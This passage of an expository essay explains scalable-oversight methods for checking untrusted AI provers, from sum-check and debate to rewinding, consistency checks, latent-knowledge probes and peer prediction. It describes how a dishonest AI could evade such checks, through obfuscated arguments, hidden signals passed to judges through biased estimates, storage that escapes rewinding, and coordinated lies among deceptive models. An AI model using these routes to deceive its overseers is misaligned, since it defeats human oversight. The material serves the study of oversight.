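The prover could have escaped detection with a lucky challenge. Two different formulas of the form aX + b agree for at most one value of X, and 3X + 1 agrees with the true 2X + 1 only at 0. If the first challenge had been 0, a 1 in 101 chance, the prover's next claim would have been true, and it could have answered honestly from then on. Otherwise, the prover has to send a second false formula, which also agrees with the true one for at most one challenge. The total chance of escaping detection is therefore at most 1/101 + 1/101 = 2/101, or just under 2 percent.

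Tang gives the general version of this argument in *Sumcheck*. For a polynomial in m variables with degree at most d in each, and arithmetic modulo a prime p, a lying prover escapes detection with probability at most dm/p. The verifier can make this bound arbitrarily small by choosing a larger prime. With fifty variables, degree 1 and a prime of about 2⁶¹, the bound is about 2 in 10¹⁷.

### What the consistency checks do

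Suppose the verifier skips the last step, or asks the prover for the value of g(7, 10) instead of calculating it. The prover answers 87, which is consistent with the rest of its account. It can always find a formula whose values at 0 and 1 add up to the total it needs, so without the last check a careful liar passes every time, however many rounds there are.

The consistency checks are still necessary. The value g(7, 10) isn't one of the four numbers in the sum, so by itself it doesn't show whether the total is 4 or 5. The checks connect it to the total by turning a false claim about four values into a false claim about two, and then about one. The verifier can check that last claim by calculating the value itself.

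The challenges also have to be unpredictable. A prover that knows the first challenge will be 7 can look for a formula whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 5 and whose value at 7 is the true total, 15. One such formula is 33X + 87. Its values at 0 and 1 are 87 and 120, which add up to 207, or 5 modulo 101. At 7 it gives 318, which is 15 modulo 101. The prover's next claim is then true, so it can send the honest formula X + 7 and pass the last check whatever the second challenge is, and the verifier accepts a false sum.

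A prover who knew only the second challenge in advance could also cheat. After reaching 22, a prover who expects a 10 can send 91X + 16, which adds up to 22 and gives the true 17 at 10. Unanticipated questions likewise lose their value once a suspect can prepare for them. Without randomness, an interactive proof can establish no more than an ordinary written proof, because the prover can work out the whole conversation in advance.

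### Debate between two AI systems

Sum-check works because two different polynomials of low degree differ at almost every point, so a random challenge will probably reveal the difference. Errors in most claims aren't spread out this way. If one clause in a thousand-page contract is wrong, a random page will probably be fine. The verifier needs some other way to find the error, such as an opponent who knows where it is.

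Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed using a second AI system as that opponent. The two systems answer the same question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each system for winning. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie in such a debate, a claim they treat as something to test in each setting.

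One of its examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose a debater, Alice, claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She has to divide her total between the two halves of the range, and reports four primes below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The other debater, Bob, knows the first figure is right, so he challenges the second. Alice then claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob challenges the second figure again, and Alice claims one prime in 12–13 and one in 14–15. Bob picks 14–15, so Alice has to claim that 14 or 15 is prime. She chooses 15, and the judge shows the claim is false by dividing 15 by 3.

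Alice's figures added up at every stage, and the judge checked only one number. For primes up to a billion, about thirty splits in half would be enough to reach a single number. Bob chose which half to examine at each stage, a role that random challenges play in sum-check. If the judge had picked the halves at random, the debate would have reached 15 only one time in sixteen.

The debate must also end in something the judge can check, rather than another assertion. Irving and colleagues note that debating whether a coin landed heads or tails is useless if the coin is never revealed. In their experiment, two programs saw a handwritten digit and argued for different readings of it, while a judge program saw only the pixels they chose to reveal. The debaters could pick misleading pixels but couldn't falsify them.

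The judge named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time when shown six random pixels. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest side won 88.9 percent of the time if the liar had to name its false digit at the start, and 74.4 percent if it didn't. Once the liar commits to a digit, the honest debater can choose pixels that count against that digit.

### When the debaters have limited computing power

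Bob could challenge the right half only because he could count the primes himself. The original theory allowed the debaters unlimited computing power, which no real system has. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces debates in which the honest side can win with little more computing than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

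Researchers can't apply sum-check directly to tasks like drafting a contract, because these depend on human judgement at many points and nobody knows how to write human judgement as a polynomial. Complexity theorists model it as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how it works. The main theorems about interactive proofs fail for calculations that consult arbitrary oracles, but debate can still handle such calculations.

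In the simplest protocol, one debater writes out its whole argument step by step, the other picks a step it thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgements stays the same whether the argument has a hundred steps or a million. The paper's example is an AI reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The AI excludes one study because of a clear flaw in its methods. People may disagree about the flaw, so the AI must estimate what share of human raters would see it, say three-quarters. If its opponent disputes the estimate, raters look at that one study, and the AI wins if their answers are close enough to three-quarters.

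A fixed number of judgements can still be large. Even if an error in the ratings changes the final probability by no more than its own size, the paper's protocol tests the estimate to within a fifth of a percentage point, and its formula requires millions of ratings of the disputed step. The result shows what is possible in principle, but a practical version would need far fewer ratings.

The protocol also requires an argument that the AI can write out in full, in steps that people can judge. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, that argument can be far too long to write out even when the AI's own calculation is short. The debaters then have to split the claim into parts and explore one branch at a time, as Alice and Bob did, which brings back a problem already seen in debates between people.

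### A flaw that neither debater can find

*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, reports experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges. Dishonest debaters could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

The 617-digit number RSA-2048 is a simple example. A quick test shows that it is the product of smaller numbers, but finding them is far harder. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factors below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't tell which without factoring the number. If the honest debater guesses, and keeps guessing as the ranges get smaller, it will almost certainly end at a range that contains no factor, where the dishonest debater's claim is true.

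The judge in this debate could easily check the final claim by division, but the debate provides no way to find the false claim among the true ones. In a debate about an unrevealed coin, by contrast, everyone knows which claim matters, but nobody can check it.

The judge can't reject every argument of this kind, because a dishonest debater can also claim that a long, correct argument contains an error somewhere. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater trusts and the other doesn't. Barnes and Christiano doubt that the RSA example itself would mislead a judge, since the honest debater could explain that factoring is hard, so failing to find an error means little. They found no similar feature in the physics arguments that would alert the judge.

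They also describe a general recipe in which the debater picks a subclaim and argues for it, many times over. Each subclaim should be probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50 percent likely to be true if the answer is wrong. If the answer is wrong, some of the subclaims will be false, but the debater doesn't need to know which ones.

Judges can trust an argument that passes random checks if those checks would probably have caught any flaw that ruins its conclusion. This holds for short arguments and for long ones that fail only if many steps are wrong. If a single bad step among a thousand can ruin the conclusion, thirty random checks will find it only 3 percent of the time. If the conclusion fails only when at least a hundred steps are bad, thirty checks will find at least one of them about 96 percent of the time.

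### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

A later protocol, prover-estimator debate, no longer requires the honest side to locate the error. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues first presented it in 2025 in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, and their July 2026 version corrects a mistake in the main theorem. The prover, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims, and the estimator, Bob, only has to give a probability for each. Alice then picks a subclaim and states whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with that subclaim until they reach a claim for a human to judge.

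Alice can't profit from hiding an error that she can't find herself, because her reward depends on how far off Bob's estimate is, and she gains only if she has the direction right. Suppose she offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither of them knows which. Bob gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only 10 percentage points and she earns little. If she hides the flaw in the same way at the next level, he will be off by about 1 point.

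The protocol must also work when Alice is honest and Bob isn't. In each round before the last, it compares Bob's estimate for a claim with what his estimates for its subclaims imply. If he changes from false estimates to true ones along the way, the protocol penalizes him for the inconsistency. If he stays consistent to the end, he has to give a false estimate for a final claim that a human then judges. Sum-check likewise leaves a consistent liar with a false final claim that someone else can check.

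These guarantees need two main assumptions. An honest Alice must know the answers to all her subclaims, and her argument must be stable. An argument is stable if, when each answer to a subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρε, for some modest number ρ. In the paper's example, the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. If a hundred steps must all be right, ρ is 100, because one step could always be wrong even though each has only a 1 percent chance of error.

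Long chains of deduction are therefore usually unstable, and the paper suggests leaving mathematical subclaims to computer-checked proofs. If Alice knows only an unstable argument for a true claim, the protocol rejects it. This makes the protocol less useful but doesn't let false claims through, since the guarantee against a dishonest Alice doesn't depend on stability. However, that guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so training should reward right answers, but the winner of any particular debate could still be wrong.

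### Checking a single AI

All these debates assume that a capable system will argue for the truth. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, point out that this may be unrealistic, and study what a judge can verify with only one untrusted prover. For some calculations, such as one whose result depends on every one of a million human judgements being right, the verifier has to check them all.

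The paper therefore considers robust calculations, whose results stay the same if a small share of the human judgements change. A prover with a false result must then have misreported many judgements, and random checks will probably find one. It argues that calculations based on human judgement ought to be robust anyway, because people make mistakes. Asking several people each question and taking the majority answer could make a calculation more robust.

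Spot checks work only if the prover has fixed all its answers before it learns which ones the verifier will check. Otherwise it could give correct answers where it will be checked and false ones elsewhere. Chen and colleagues prevent this by making the prover first send short summaries that keep it from changing its answers later, but their methods still require a lot of work from the verifier.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, October 2026) reduces that work by using the fact that an AI system's state, unlike a human suspect's, can be saved and restored. Once the prover has worked out its answers, the verifier saves the prover's state, asks for one answer, restores the saved state, and asks for another. The prover has no memory of the first question, so its second answer can't depend on it. The method separates a single speaker from its own earlier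 answers, much as Daniel separated two elders from each other. Barnes and Christiano had already proposed questioning saved copies of debaters, to stop them changing what an ambiguous statement meant.

In a test, the verifier made a median of about 76 checks on calculations with up to 67 million calls to a program that classified images. Its chance of accepting a false result was about one in a trillion. So few random checks can give that much confidence only if a false result requires errors in about 30 percent of the calls. That is a lot of robustness to expect from a real task. Because the calls went to a program, the test doesn't show how well the method would work with human judges.

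Rewinding removes the need for a truthful opponent, but Guan and colleagues stress that the guarantee fails if the prover can use storage that the verifier doesn't rewind. An AI agent that can write to a file or send a message might have such storage.

A second October paper, *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026), concerns evidence that the verifier isn't allowed to see. It gives the example of an employer who needs to know whether an AI was right to declare someone fit to work at heights, but has no right to the person's medical records. The paper proves that no protocol can verify every calculation that consults an oracle while keeping such evidence hidden, even if the verifier has plenty of time, and that debate doesn't help.

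To illustrate the proof, suppose a prover claims to have a secret drug molecule that passes every laboratory test. A cheat could pick any molecule and make up its results. The verifier can catch the cheat only by testing that molecule, which requires knowing its structure. A protocol that reliably caught cheats would therefore also make honest provers reveal their secret.

In the paper's solution, the laboratory digitally signs its results. The prover can then prove that it holds signed results supporting its claim without revealing them. This works for any calculation and requires neither an honest opponent nor robustness. Unlike the suspect's photograph of a receipt, a signed result counts as a checkable fact even when it comes from a liar, because the liar can't forge the signature.

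The verifier has to trust the signer instead. A signature shows that the laboratory reported a result, but the result could still be wrong. The proof also assumes that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. If a physician's opinion varied from day to day, a prover could keep asking and submit only the signed opinion it preferred.

### If the final claim is beyond the judge

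| Protocol | What leads to the lie | What the judge must be able to check | What else has to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-check | Random challenges | One value of the polynomial | The prover can't predict the challenges |
| Debate (2018) | The opponent | One final statement | The honest debater can find the flaw |
| Doubly-efficient debate | The opponent | One step of a written argument | The AI can write out the whole argument in steps people can judge |
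| Prover-estimator debate | Alice's choice of subclaim | One lowest-level claim | An honest Alice knows the answers and has a stable argument |
| Rewinding | Random spot checks | A sample of the judgements | The result is robust and the prover has no outside memory |
| Signed answers | No search needed | Whether the signatures are genuine | The signer is honest |

If the verifier in sum-check can't calculate g(7, 10), the liar always wins. Human judges can usually assess a debate's last claim to some degree, but the debate is only as reliable as their verdict on it. If judges get such claims right 80 percent of the time, a liar who can steer every debate to one of them will win a fifth of the time. Taking the majority of three judges would reduce this to about a tenth, but only if their mistakes are independent. If most people share a misconception, doubly-efficient debate rewards the debater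 who predicts it correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work with a judge who is wrong about some questions.

A judge can sometimes check the final claim without understanding it. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, which narrows to whether one statement about "free functors" follows from three others. Someone who has never heard of free functors could still see that it does, just as anyone can see that if all A are B and all B are C, then all A are C. They expected readers to feel uneasy about relying on this, since one debater might slip in a step that only looks logical.

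Even a competent judge's check leaves some room for manipulation. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can win honestly while using the debate to send the judge other information. Doubly-efficient debate has to tolerate small errors in the estimates, so a debater could report 75.1 percent instead of 75 without losing. By consistently reporting values that are slightly too high or too low, it can signal something unrelated to the question, and the amount it conveys can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The paper suggests having the opponent look for a persistent bias across many rounds, which makes this harder but doesn't rule out other hidden signals.

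## Testing and training AI on consistency when the right answers are unknown

Each of these protocols ends in a checkable claim, but people want to ask AI many questions whose answers nobody can check yet. Examples include a forecast for 2035 and a chess engine's judgement of a single position, since the best engines play far better than any human. Researchers have therefore tried using consistency instead, first to find errors in AI systems and later to train them.

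### Catching contradictions

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested models on groups of questions whose right answers must be related in a known way, even though nobody knows the answers. For instance, a team can't win the World Cup without getting through the group stage, so a forecaster that gives a team a 50 percent chance of winning must give it at least a 50 percent chance of getting through. If it gives only 40 percent for getting through, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong.

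Chess has similar rules. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating the board makes no difference to who should win. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine that scores positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), on 200,000 such positions. In 0.09 percent of cases, or about 180 positions, rotating or mirroring the board changed the score by more than 0.5. In one position from a master-level game, the engine put Black's chance of winning at 68 percent and recommended a move, but after that move it put the chance at zero.

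Language models of the time did much worse. The probabilities that an event will and won't happen should add up to one, but GPT-4's totals were off by more than 0.2 on 10.9 percent of questions and GPT-3.5-turbo's on 52.6 percent. Both models seriously violated Bayes' rule, which links the probability of A given B to that of B given A, on more than half of the questions that tested it. When asked to make bail decisions, GPT-3.5-turbo refused bail in 78 of 1,560 cases but would have granted it if the suspect's criminal record had been worse.

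These models are now old, but the logic of the test hasn't changed. As with a suspect's answers, a contradiction proves that something is wrong, but passing the test proves very little. A forecaster that answered "50 percent" to every question would pass even though its forecasts were worthless. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite would add up to one, its answers to reworded questions would be identical, and both sides of Bayes' rule would equal 0.25.

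Improving a model on one check may not help with the others. When the researchers prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, its serious violations of the rule about opposites fell from 10.9 to 2.9 percent, but its violations on reworded questions rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent.

Fluri and colleagues suggest that checks like these could also expose dishonest answers, assuming that consistency is easier for a model when its answers are true. Human liars who had time to prepare were about as consistent as honest people, so this assumption needs its own evidence.

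### Looking for truth inside a model

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces an answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) thought the activations might show whether a statement is true even when the model's answer is false. Researchers call the problem of recovering such information eliciting latent knowledge. Burns and colleagues wanted to solve it without giving their method any right answers, by looking for something in the activations that behaves consistently, as truth does.

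Their method, contrast-consistent search, works as follows.

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into two statements, one answering "yes" (x⁺) and one answering "no" (x⁻).
2. Record the model's activations for both. Subtract the average for all the "yes" statements from each "yes" statement, and do the same for "no", so that the word itself doesn't give the answer away.
3. Train a probe, a simple formula that converts the activations for a statement into a number p between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the statement is true.
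4. Adjust the probe to make the following loss, averaged over all the questions, as small as possible:

L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term penalizes inconsistency, because the probabilities of "yes" and "no" should add up to one. A probe could satisfy it by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalizes indecision. If the probe gives 0.9 to "yes" and 0.3 to "no", the first term is 0.04 and the second is 0.09, for a loss of 0.13. A probe that gives 0.5 to both has a loss of 0.25. Only a probe that gives 1 to one answer and 0 to the other has a loss of zero.

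Across five models and ten sets of questions, the probes were right 71.2 percent of the time on average, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers. When the researchers put a series of wrong answers in front of each question, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but the accuracy of the probes on its activations didn't fall.

However, the loss doesn't distinguish truth from its exact reversal, because swapping p(x⁺) and p(x⁻) for every question leaves both terms unchanged. Thagard's theory of coherence had the same difficulty. To score their probes, Burns and colleagues used whichever version, original or reversed, got more answers right, so they needed the right answers to choose between them.

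If a probe has found either truth or its reversal, one known answer is enough to tell which. But a probe that is right 71 percent of the time has a 29 percent chance of getting a randomly chosen question wrong, so using several known answers would be safer.

Burns and colleagues note that statements joined by "and" could in principle show whether a probe has true and false reversed, without any known answers. For example, "22 + 59 = 237 and 7 is prime" is false because its first half is false. A reversed probe would label the first half true, the second half false and the whole statement true. A statement joined by "and" can't be true if either half is false, so a probe that gives these labels must be reversed. This test requires knowing what "and" means, but not any arithmetic.

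### Why any other feature would do as well

Burns and colleagues had expected few features of a model other than truth to meet their two conditions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every possible way of answering the questions meets them. For any rule h that gives each question a 1 for "yes" or a 0 for "no", the probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h has a loss of 0. The first term is [h − h]² = 0, and the second is 0 because either h or 1 − h is 0.

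The table applies three such rules to three questions.

| Rule | Are cats mammals? | Is 22 + 59 = 237? | Is 7 prime? | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the true answer | Yes | No | Yes | 0 |
| Give the false answer | No | Yes | No | 0 |
| Answer "yes" if the question contains a digit | No | Yes | Yes | 0 |

Three questions have eight possible sets of answers, and all eight have a loss of zero. A thousand questions have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets, only one of which is entirely correct, so one known answer generally wouldn't be enough to identify it. For example, someone who knew only whether 7 is prime couldn't choose between the first and third rules, because they agree on that answer.

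The theorem leaves open which rule a probe will learn in practice. Real probes are simple formulas, so they can't express most of these rules, and truth might be the easiest one to find. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by putting the word "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, at the end of each movie review prompt and training probes to classify the reviews as positive or negative. With these words added, the probes did no better than chance, and many identified the added word perfectly instead.

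In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, which the researchers also chose at random. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion rather than whether the review was positive, though Farquhar and colleagues point out that they may have detected only whether her opinion matched the proposed answer. In another experiment, the prompt explained that Alice always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the probes then gave Alice's wrong answers for companies and the right answers for everything else.

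This last result is the most worrying for anyone hoping to fix the method by adding more rules, such as one about "and". Such a rule would exclude the word "Banana" but not the beliefs of a consistent character. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a model trained to predict text from the internet benefits from representing what many different people believe, and a consistent person's beliefs obey the same logical rules as the truth. Like Schlick's fairy tale, those beliefs can be consistent without being true.

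### Labels that predict one another

Contrast-consistent search compares each answer only with its own opposite. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, got much better results by comparing each answer with all the others. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, starts with a set of claims, such as proposed solutions to maths problems, and a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training. It looks for the set D of true-or-false labels that maximizes

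U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

I(D) is the number of contradictions, such as when two different answers to the same problem are both labeled "true". P(D) measures mutual predictability. For each claim, the model reads all the other claims with their labels and assigns a probability to that claim's label. P(D) is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. The number α sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions.

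Nobody could try every set of labels for thousands of claims, so the method starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time. After each change, it repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally if the score falls, which helps it escape from a poor start. Finally, the researchers train the model on the resulting labels.

One of the paper's examples shows how this can tell truth from its reversal. It has four claims:

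1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests.

Exactly one of the first two claims can be true, and exactly one of the last two, which leaves four possible sets of labels. Two of these are hard to predict because they favour honesty in one case and cheating in the other. The other two are the sensible set and its exact reversal. The pretrained model favours the sensible set because its training text makes it rate "honesty is more harmless than lying" as more likely to be true than false.

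Wen and colleagues compared the results with those from training on labels from people or an answer key. The table shows the percentage of new questions answered correctly.

| Task | Contrast-consistent search | Internal Coherence Maximization | Training on supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting common misconceptions | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 (answer key) |
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 (answer key) |
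| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 (human labels) |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | Not tested | 79.7 | 80.5 (answer key) |

The researchers found these results suspiciously good, so they repeated the experiments with a file without labels, and one of them reproduced the findings with different code. They also used the method to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained on the human labels Anthropic uses for its products, although it did worse on maths and coding.

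Avoiding contradictions contributed surprisingly little to this success. Without the penalty for contradictions, accuracy on common misconceptions fell only moderately. The penalty mattered more for choosing between replies, because without it the search almost always gave every claim the same label. Wen and colleagues conclude that mutual predictability accounts for most of the success.

In the blog task, people were consistent but often wrong. Five people compared pairs of posts, and their answers never contradicted one another, but only 60 percent were right on the test posts. The model's answers were also consistent, and about 80 percent were right. The only way to tell that the model did better was to check the answers against the bloggers' own statements of their gender.

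Wen and colleagues also designed a task that their method was bound to fail. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, and counted a poem as better if it contained the word "sun". They told the model only to judge which of two poems was better. The method did no better than chance, because the model needed to be told what this person liked. It could not work that out from what it had learned about poetry or by making its judgments consistent.

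### Pretraining as a hidden link to the facts

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of how these methods find so many right answers when they are given none for the task. It defines coherence as the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a set of answers taken together. Coherence therefore depends on what the model has already learned, as well as on how the answers relate to one another.

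They give the example of a model that has learned that 30 percent of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and that 17.5 percent put mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries. Mayonnaise on both is the more coherent answer, even though mustard is more popular on burgers and ketchup on fries. But it would be wrong for 70 percent of people. The model can work out which sauces people tend to combine, but not what a particular person eats.

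Their main theoretical results concern a learner that has N labelled examples and prefers answers that are coherent according to some earlier model. With probability at least 1 − δ,

accuracy ≥ 1 − √[(2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N]

G is larger when the earlier model assigns a lower joint probability to the complete set of right answers. If that probability is 2⁻¹⁰, G is about 21.4, and with 1,000 labelled examples and δ = 0.05, the learner is guaranteed to be right at least 77 percent of the time. If the probability is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the guarantee drops to 36 percent. Qiu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a bound of this kind is highest when the earlier model is as close as possible to the process that generates the data. They argue that in practice this means using a pretrained model.

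The guarantee no longer holds when there are no labelled examples, which is the case Internal Coherence Maximization is designed for. Qiu and colleagues suggest that pretraining has already supplied the examples, so fitting new answers to the model also fits them to the text it learned from. They offer this as a conjecture supported by an informal argument.

The explanation is plausible. People wrote much of the training text after measuring something, looking it up or seeing it happen, so a label that fits the text has an indirect link to the facts. This would also explain why the method failed on the sun poems, where the text contained nothing relevant. But an overseer can't trace a particular label back to a record, and the text contains errors. The 90.9 percent score on common misconceptions shows that the method can avoid repeating popular errors, although other writers had already corrected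 these.

Qiu and colleagues reply similarly to the worry about coherent falsehoods. They argue that pretraining makes most of these falsehoods improbable, but leave open whether pretraining is enough to single out the truth.

Qiu and colleagues' experiments also show that searching for coherence for too long can reduce accuracy. A small model's accuracy on maths problems rose from 24.9 to 35.6 percent over forty rounds, but individual runs had peaked at 45.9 percent on average, typically around halfway through. The researchers recommend stopping when accuracy starts to fall, but detecting that requires some known answers.

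### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

Peer prediction applies a similar idea to several models at once. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it from methods for getting honest answers out of people when nobody can check them. Several models answer the same question. Another model, the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer is, then reads a second model's answer and estimates again. The second model's score is

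log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

where the source is the model being scored and the target is the model whose answer the expert predicts. If reading the source's answer raises the expert's estimate from 20 to 40 percent, the source scores log 2, or about 0.69. If it lowers the estimate to 10 percent, the source scores −0.69. The idea is that an informed, honest answer helps predict even other models' mistakes, much as someone who has solved a tricky problem can guess where others will slip.

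The paper proves that no model can expect to gain by lying if all the models share background beliefs and all the others are honest. A second theorem relaxes the assumption of shared beliefs for large and varied groups. Neither theorem covers models that coordinate their lies. If every model swapped "yes" and "no", and the expert knew it, their answers would predict one another exactly as well as before.

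In the main training experiment, the researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, which restored most of the lost accuracy. The expert had only 135 million parameters. Asking a model with 7 billion parameters to judge the answers directly worked less well.

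Small experts often did better than large ones at detecting deception. The researchers suggest that a weak expert can't work out the answer alone, so it relies more on what it reads, and a misleading answer makes its predictions worse than it would a strong expert's. The honest copy of a model outscored its deceptive twin on 44 to 81 percent of questions, depending on the models. The correlation between scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy.

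The researchers also varied the number of deceivers among four copies of one model. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceiver scored worse than the honest copies, but two or three deceivers scored better. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest copies still mostly scored better, though results were mixed when three of the four copies were deceptive. The deceivers followed similar instructions but did not actively conspire, so the experiment doesn't test the hardest case. As with witnesses, agreement among models is weak evidence if their lies have a common source.

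Qiu, Carroll and Allen recommend choosing an expert by trying several on a small set of questions with known answers. In practice, then, the method still needs some known answers, though far fewer than ordinary training does.

### Premises that fill a gap

An answer can also be wrong because the question included false information. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on 995 questions it had answered correctly thirty times out of thirty. When the questions came with misleading context, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer, the model's accuracy fell to 33.8 percent. Its earlier perfect consistency did little to predict how it would answer under different conditions.

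Models seem more likely to notice a missing fact than an invented one. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) added unsupported premises to maths problems. One problem asked for a total in dollars but gave no price. When the added premise was that Jones was born in Ohio, the model answered that it had no financial information. When the premise was that Jones sold each item for $3, the model multiplied 14 by 3 and answered $42.

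Four models with 2 to 26 billion parameters objected to the question 8 to 30 percentage points less often when the premise was usable. The problem can't be completed using Jones's birthplace, but it can be completed using the invented price, which contradicts nothing. The suspect's claim that Sam paid filled the gap in the bank statement in the same way.

Accepting the price isn't necessarily a mistake, because the person asking may be entitled to stipulate it. Madiraju didn't tell the models to use only the original problem, and didn't show that the premises were false. The scoring also relied on matching phrases, with only 40 responses checked by hand.

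Another test avoids the first of these difficulties. Madiraju deleted or changed a number in one model's partly finished working whose correct value was clear from the original problem. When the number was missing from a late step, the model still reached the right answer 97.9 percent of the time, compared with only 34.5 percent when the number was wrong.

Models that judged other models' solutions didn't follow this pattern. The largest judge objected to 29.3 percent of solutions containing an invented fact, but to only 4.7 percent of those with a missing step. Some of the missing steps were easy to infer, so passing those solutions may have been reasonable. Asking for more care didn't help in the one case Madiraju tried. When a small model was prompted to decide whether to answer each question, reject it or ask for more information, its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.8 to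 39.2 percent, and it correctly rejected fewer contradictory questions.

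## What an overseer can still check about a superhuman AI's claims

Several models accepted the invented $3 price, but anyone with the original maths problem could have seen that the price wasn't in it. An overseer, the person or system that must judge an AI's answers, will often have nothing comparable to check them against. The difficulty of a question for people doesn't determine whether an overseer can check the answer. Even a simple question about why a model did something may be impossible to settle, but when an AI helped to prove a conjecture in 2026 that mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1859, outsiders had excellent grounds for accepting the proof within a day.

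It is more useful to sort an AI's claims by what could expose a false one.

| Kind of claim | Example | What could expose a false claim | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries a certificate | A computer-checkable proof | Checking the certificate | At once |
| Reproduces a record | An explanation of how somebody generated certain published numbers | Comparing its output with the numbers | At once |
| Settled by events | A forecast | The event | Later, perhaps too late |
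| Meets no record in time | The AI's own motives, or effects a century away | Nothing the overseer can read yet | Unknown |

### Claims that carry a certificate

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that turn a list of numbers into a new list of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. Some of these maps are locally invertible, meaning that they never send two neighbouring points to the same place. According to the conjecture, such a map never sends any two points to the same place, however far apart they are, and another map of the same kind can undo it. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, sets out a map in three dimensions, discovered with the help of Anthropic's model Fable, that shows this is false:

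F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

The first check is that the Jacobian determinant of the map F, a quantity calculated from its rates of change, is a nonzero constant, which guarantees local invertibility. It is −2. The second check is that F sends different points to the same place, and it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), for instance, 1 + xy is −1/2, so the first coordinate of the result is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4.

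Finding the map was much harder than checking it. The determinant of a map like this could have 1,329 coefficients besides the constant, and all of them have to vanish, but a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao therefore thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed. Confirming that the map works doesn't require knowing how Fable helped to find it or whether Fable is honest. The certificate has no bearing on the two-dimensional case of the conjecture, which is still open.

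A certificate can also be too long for anyone to read. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis (a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers) that he had worked out with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages.

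The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers four questions:

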